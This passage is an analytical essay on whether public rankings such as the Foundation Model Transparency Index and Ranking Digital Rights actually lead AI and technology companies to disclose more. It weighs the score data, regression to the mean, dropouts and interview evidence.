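Bommasani and colleagues compared the eight developers that returned in 2024 with the six newcomers to see whether being ranked earlier had an effect. They took the idea from research on commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and named the companies when they published the results.

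About a year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three systems and added one each from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. It found that all three named companies had released updates within seven months of the first study. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's system misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

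This is fairly good evidence that naming companies changed what they did. Amazon and Kairos could have read the first study too, but they still lagged behind the companies it named. The researchers ran the tests themselves, so a company couldn't improve its result by writing a better answer. But the study covers only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name. The first study also didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so their systems may have improved as well, from an even worse start.

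In the same comparison for the index, returning developers averaged 58.25 and newcomers 57.5, which suggests that having been ranked before made little or no difference. With so few companies, though, the result depends on how one calculates it.

| 2024 scores | Returning developers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.25 | 57.5 |
| Median | 54.5 | 59 |
| Average without the StarCoder group, the highest scorer | 54.4 | 57.5 |
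| Average without Adept, the lowest scorer | 58.25 | 62.4 |

The main problem, which a bigger sample wouldn't solve, is that the newcomers were also about to be ranked. They had seen the 2023 results and the 100 questions, and they knew that the team would publish their scores next to everyone else's. If companies respond to the prospect of a public score, both groups would have responded and the gap between them would be about zero, just as it would be if companies didn't care about the ranking at all.

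If the returning developers had scored higher than the new ones, the reason would also have been unclear. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the returning companies had already been scored once and had argued about the results, which may have made it easier for them to write a report. Their higher scores could then have come from practice rather than the pressure of being ranked. Comparing what the two groups had made public before the 2024 process began would have been more informative. The paper charts this for each company but doesn't compare the groups.

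Both groups also consist of volunteers. Eight of the ten developers from 2023 came back, and six of the nine new ones the team approached agreed to take part. Of the four lowest scorers in 2023, Cohere and Inflection dropped out, while AI21 Labs and Amazon returned and made large gains. A low rank may therefore encourage some companies to improve and others to leave, and the average score of those that remain shows only the improvement.

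Even a perfect comparison might have found a smaller effect than Raji and Buolamwini did. Fixing face recognition software improves a company's product and gives nothing away to rivals, whereas publishing training data may help both rivals and people who want to sue the company. A company therefore has to be more embarrassed before disclosure is worthwhile.

### Low scorers rose and high scorers fell

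Of the six companies scored in all three editions, the two that started lowest gained points between 2023 and 2025 (Amazon 27 and AI21 Labs 41), while the two that started highest lost points (OpenAI 13 and Meta 23). Embarrassment over low scores could explain the gains, and the companies that had done well might have felt free to relax.

Chance could produce much of this pattern, however. A score reflects lasting habits and also temporary circumstances, such as whether the company has just released a well-documented model. Companies with very high or low scores have often had unusually good or bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat itself. Their next scores therefore tend to be closer to the average, even if nobody has changed their habits. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In its simplest form:

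expected new score = new average + r × (old score − old average)

Here r is the share of the score differences between companies that lasts from one edition to the next. It runs from 0, where the differences are all luck and the best guess for every company is the new average, to 1, where luck plays no part and each company should stay as far from the average as before. The six companies averaged 35.8 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, which gives the following ranges.

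| Company | 2023 score | Expected 2025 score, for r between 0 and 1 | Actual 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 19 to 43 | 39 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 32 to 43 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 43 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 43 to 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 43 to 55 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 43 to 61 | 31 |

Regression to the mean is enough to explain why the scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google rose. Amazon is the clearest case, because its score of 12 was for a model in private preview and would probably have risen even without a ranking.

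The other three companies went well past the average. There are better explanations for this than luck in 2025, though luck is possible because the formula predicts only what happens on average. AI21 Labs made its big gain in 2024 with the same model, by answering questions it hadn't answered before. Meta published a long paper about Llama 2 but none about Llama 4.

The pattern did not continue in 2025. Luck and embarrassment over a low score should both have helped the lower-scoring companies catch up, but they fell further behind. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the four that started above the group's average rose from an average of 64 to 66, while the five that started below it fell from 49 to 36. The upper group rose only because of IBM, but its other three companies still lost less than the lower group, an average of seven points compared with 13.

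The timing also counts against embarrassment as the main cause. Amazon and AI21 Labs made all their gains between 2023 and 2024, when the team started asking companies to write their own reports, and both lost points in 2025. That request could produce a single jump like this, but a continuing dislike of low scores wouldn't.

### Do the largest companies just avoid the bottom?

Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Their evidence is that all five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum were in the middle in 2025, with scores from 31 (Meta) to 46 (Anthropic). A cautious communications department might plausibly behave this way.

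The 2024 results don't fit it well. Four of the same five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) came tenth to thirteenth out of 14 that year. All five lost points in 2025, and their average fell from 50 to 38, so more disclosure doesn't explain their move to the middle of the ranking. They moved up because several companies that had beaten them left, Mistral's score collapsed, and the team added four low-scoring companies.

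The five could be in the middle for a simpler reason. Four of them wrote their own reports, which put them ahead of most companies that didn't. They also have the staff to write detailed usage and privacy policies, which earn downstream points, but they are more guarded than smaller companies about how they build their models. A large company with these habits would get a middling score even if it ignored the ranking.

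The members might also coordinate what they disclose, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70, so the Forum doesn't seem to impose a common policy on its members.

Other companies clearly didn't mind being at the bottom enough to act. xAI and Mistral did not contest their draft scores, though a few emails would probably have gained each of them some points, and they finished with 14 and 18. Both almost certainly knew about the index, because the paper thanks people at both companies for engaging with the project. Mistral had also written its own report a year earlier and scored 55.

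Reputation doesn't seem to matter much more to bigger names, either. By the published scores, the six companies that Wan and colleagues class as established technology firms average 41, and the seven startups average 40. (The paper gives averages of 46 and 36, which don't match its own ranking.)

xAI and Mistral may have cared about other rankings instead. Developers compete fiercely over tests of what their models can do, and a customer choosing a chatbot is more likely to look at those than at the transparency index. The index can put pressure on a company only if someone whose opinion the company cares about pays attention to it.

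### Customers as the cause

For the top three companies, those people are probably business customers. Wan and colleagues think such buyers demand more information than consumers do. In 2025 the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many upstream points, on average, as the others. If customer demand caused this difference, it might have existed even without the index.

But customers hadn't led companies to disclose much publicly before the questionnaire existed. AI21 Labs, Cohere and Amazon were already selling their models mainly to businesses in 2023, when the researchers scored only what they could find. The three averaged 24 points, and the other seven companies 43. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies of this kind give information directly to their customers, who may care less about what the public can see. This is almost the opposite of the explanation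 the team gave a year later.

Both explanations could be right. Customers give a supplier a reason to collect the facts, but the supplier can share them privately, as AI21 Labs did under confidentiality agreements. The questionnaire gives the supplier a standard way to publish them. If both are right, the ranking mostly influences small suppliers that need to win the trust of cautious buyers, and has little influence on companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney.

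That explanation fits the scores better than customers or embarrassment alone. It explains why AI21 Labs improved so much after 2023 although its type of customer hadn't changed, and why Aleph Alpha and Writer supplied so much new information the first time the team asked. Amazon is the main exception, since it also sells to businesses but scored only 39 in 2025. It may need a good score less because many companies already rent its computers.

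Stanford HAI interprets the wide spread of scores differently, as a sign that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives. The spread does show that no common incentive is strong enough to make every company disclose. But companies face different incentives, so scores would also vary widely if each company were responding to its own customers. Stanford HAI's interpretation also doesn't explain why IBM's priorities would have changed enough to raise its score from 64 one year to 95 the next.

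In their conclusion, Wan and colleagues cite AI21 Labs, Writer and IBM as evidence that the index may improve companies' incentives. IBM is the best example, since it gained 31 points after seeing how it ranked in 2024. But these three companies have the strongest commercial reasons to disclose, and IBM had sample answers to follow in 2025. To show that the ranking itself mattered, the team would need a company that improved despite having little else to gain from a high score, and none of the scored companies clearly fits that description.

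### How long the effect lasts

Facts that companies disclose because of the index usually stay public. But companies have a poor record of disclosing the same kinds of facts about their next models, which would show a lasting change of habit. AI21 Labs dropped its computation, energy and emissions figures when it moved to Jamba, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider.

Companies also became vaguer about some things without losing a point. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported using 768 Nvidia processors and 2,048 Google processors. A year later it gave only a rough total and a rough split between the two suppliers.

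The companies might have disclosed even less without the ranking, so these losses don't prove that it had no effect. In 2025, the six companies that were scored in all three editions still averaged seven points more than in 2023, despite harder questions. But nearly all of that gain comes from companies answering a questionnaire again, and nobody has tested what they would publish if the team stopped sending it.

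Many of the companies stopped taking part, and rank seems to have had nothing to do with which ones refused. The seven companies that agreed to write another report in 2025 had averaged 56 points in 2024. Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral and Anthropic, which did not write reports, had averaged 56.5. If the ranking gave companies a strong reason to stay, high scorers would probably have stayed to protect their position, or low scorers to improve theirs.

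Future scores may not make the cause clearer. The law now requires companies to disclose some of the same information, so a rise in the next edition could be due to those requirements rather than the ranking.

### What an older ranking achieved

Interviews can reveal reasons that scores can't. Lauren Kogen of Temple University evaluated the Ranking Digital Rights index in 2018 and drew on that work in *From Statistics to Stories* (2024, first published online in 2022). The index scores technology and telecommunications companies on what they publish about privacy and freedom of expression. Like the FMTI, it covers public disclosure, and its team discusses preliminary results with the companies.

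Kogen interviewed representatives of 14 civil society groups and 12 people from companies, and read the ranking's internal documents. Of the 22 companies ranked at the time, 15 had discussed their preliminary results with the ranking's team. Most of the ranked companies wanted good scores and were disappointed when they didn't get them. Eight of the 12 company interviewees said their companies had changed what they disclosed to match the ranking's recommendations.

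These interviews are more direct evidence than the FMTI's scores, because people inside the companies said the ranking was a reason for what they did. But they had an interest in sounding responsive, and half of the ranked companies gave no interview. One interviewee came from a company the index didn't rank. If none of the companies that gave no interview had changed anything, the eight would be about a third of those ranked.

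Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study as showing that the ranking had clear influence, but Kogen more cautiously describes the effect as at least limited and its extent as unclear. The published article is mainly about whether campaigners can use such rankings to win press coverage and change policy.

Most of the campaigners Kogen interviewed for *Using Data to Support Social Movements* struggled to use the data from Ranking Digital Rights' index. They valued having credible numbers to show journalists and officials, but many were overwhelmed by its tens of thousands of data points. Seven of the 14 groups knew the index and considered it highly relevant but had used its data only superficially. So the companies probably changed more because they talked with the ranking's staff and wanted a better score than because of public campaigns.

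A ranking can also help employees who already want change. Ranking Digital Rights' *Three Telecom Giants Take on Improved Human Rights Policies* quotes Carlo Manuel Drauth, who heads human rights work at the telecommunications company Telefónica. He says an internationally accepted benchmark always helps when he argues for new policies inside the company. The FMTI's creators hoped their index would help employees in this way. But Telefónica was at the top of its ranking, so his experience may not be typical.

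These findings probably apply best to the FMTI's questions about policies. A company can easily rewrite a privacy notice or explain how it handles complaints, and that was most of what Ranking Digital Rights wanted. Revealing training data or computing power is much harder for a developer that fears competitors and lawsuits. In 2025 companies did earn far more points for usage rules than for data or computing power, but they also had in 2023, before the index could have influenced them.

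Ranking Digital Rights also has a longer record, and the early progress it recorded doesn't seem to have continued. In an article published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, its team counted meaningful improvements at 17 companies between 2017 and 2018. In its first assessment of the largest technology companies in three years, Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reported that they were stagnating and that some were retreating from transparency entirely. The long gap may have weakened whatever pressure the ranking exerted, or companies may have made the easy changes first and then stopped.
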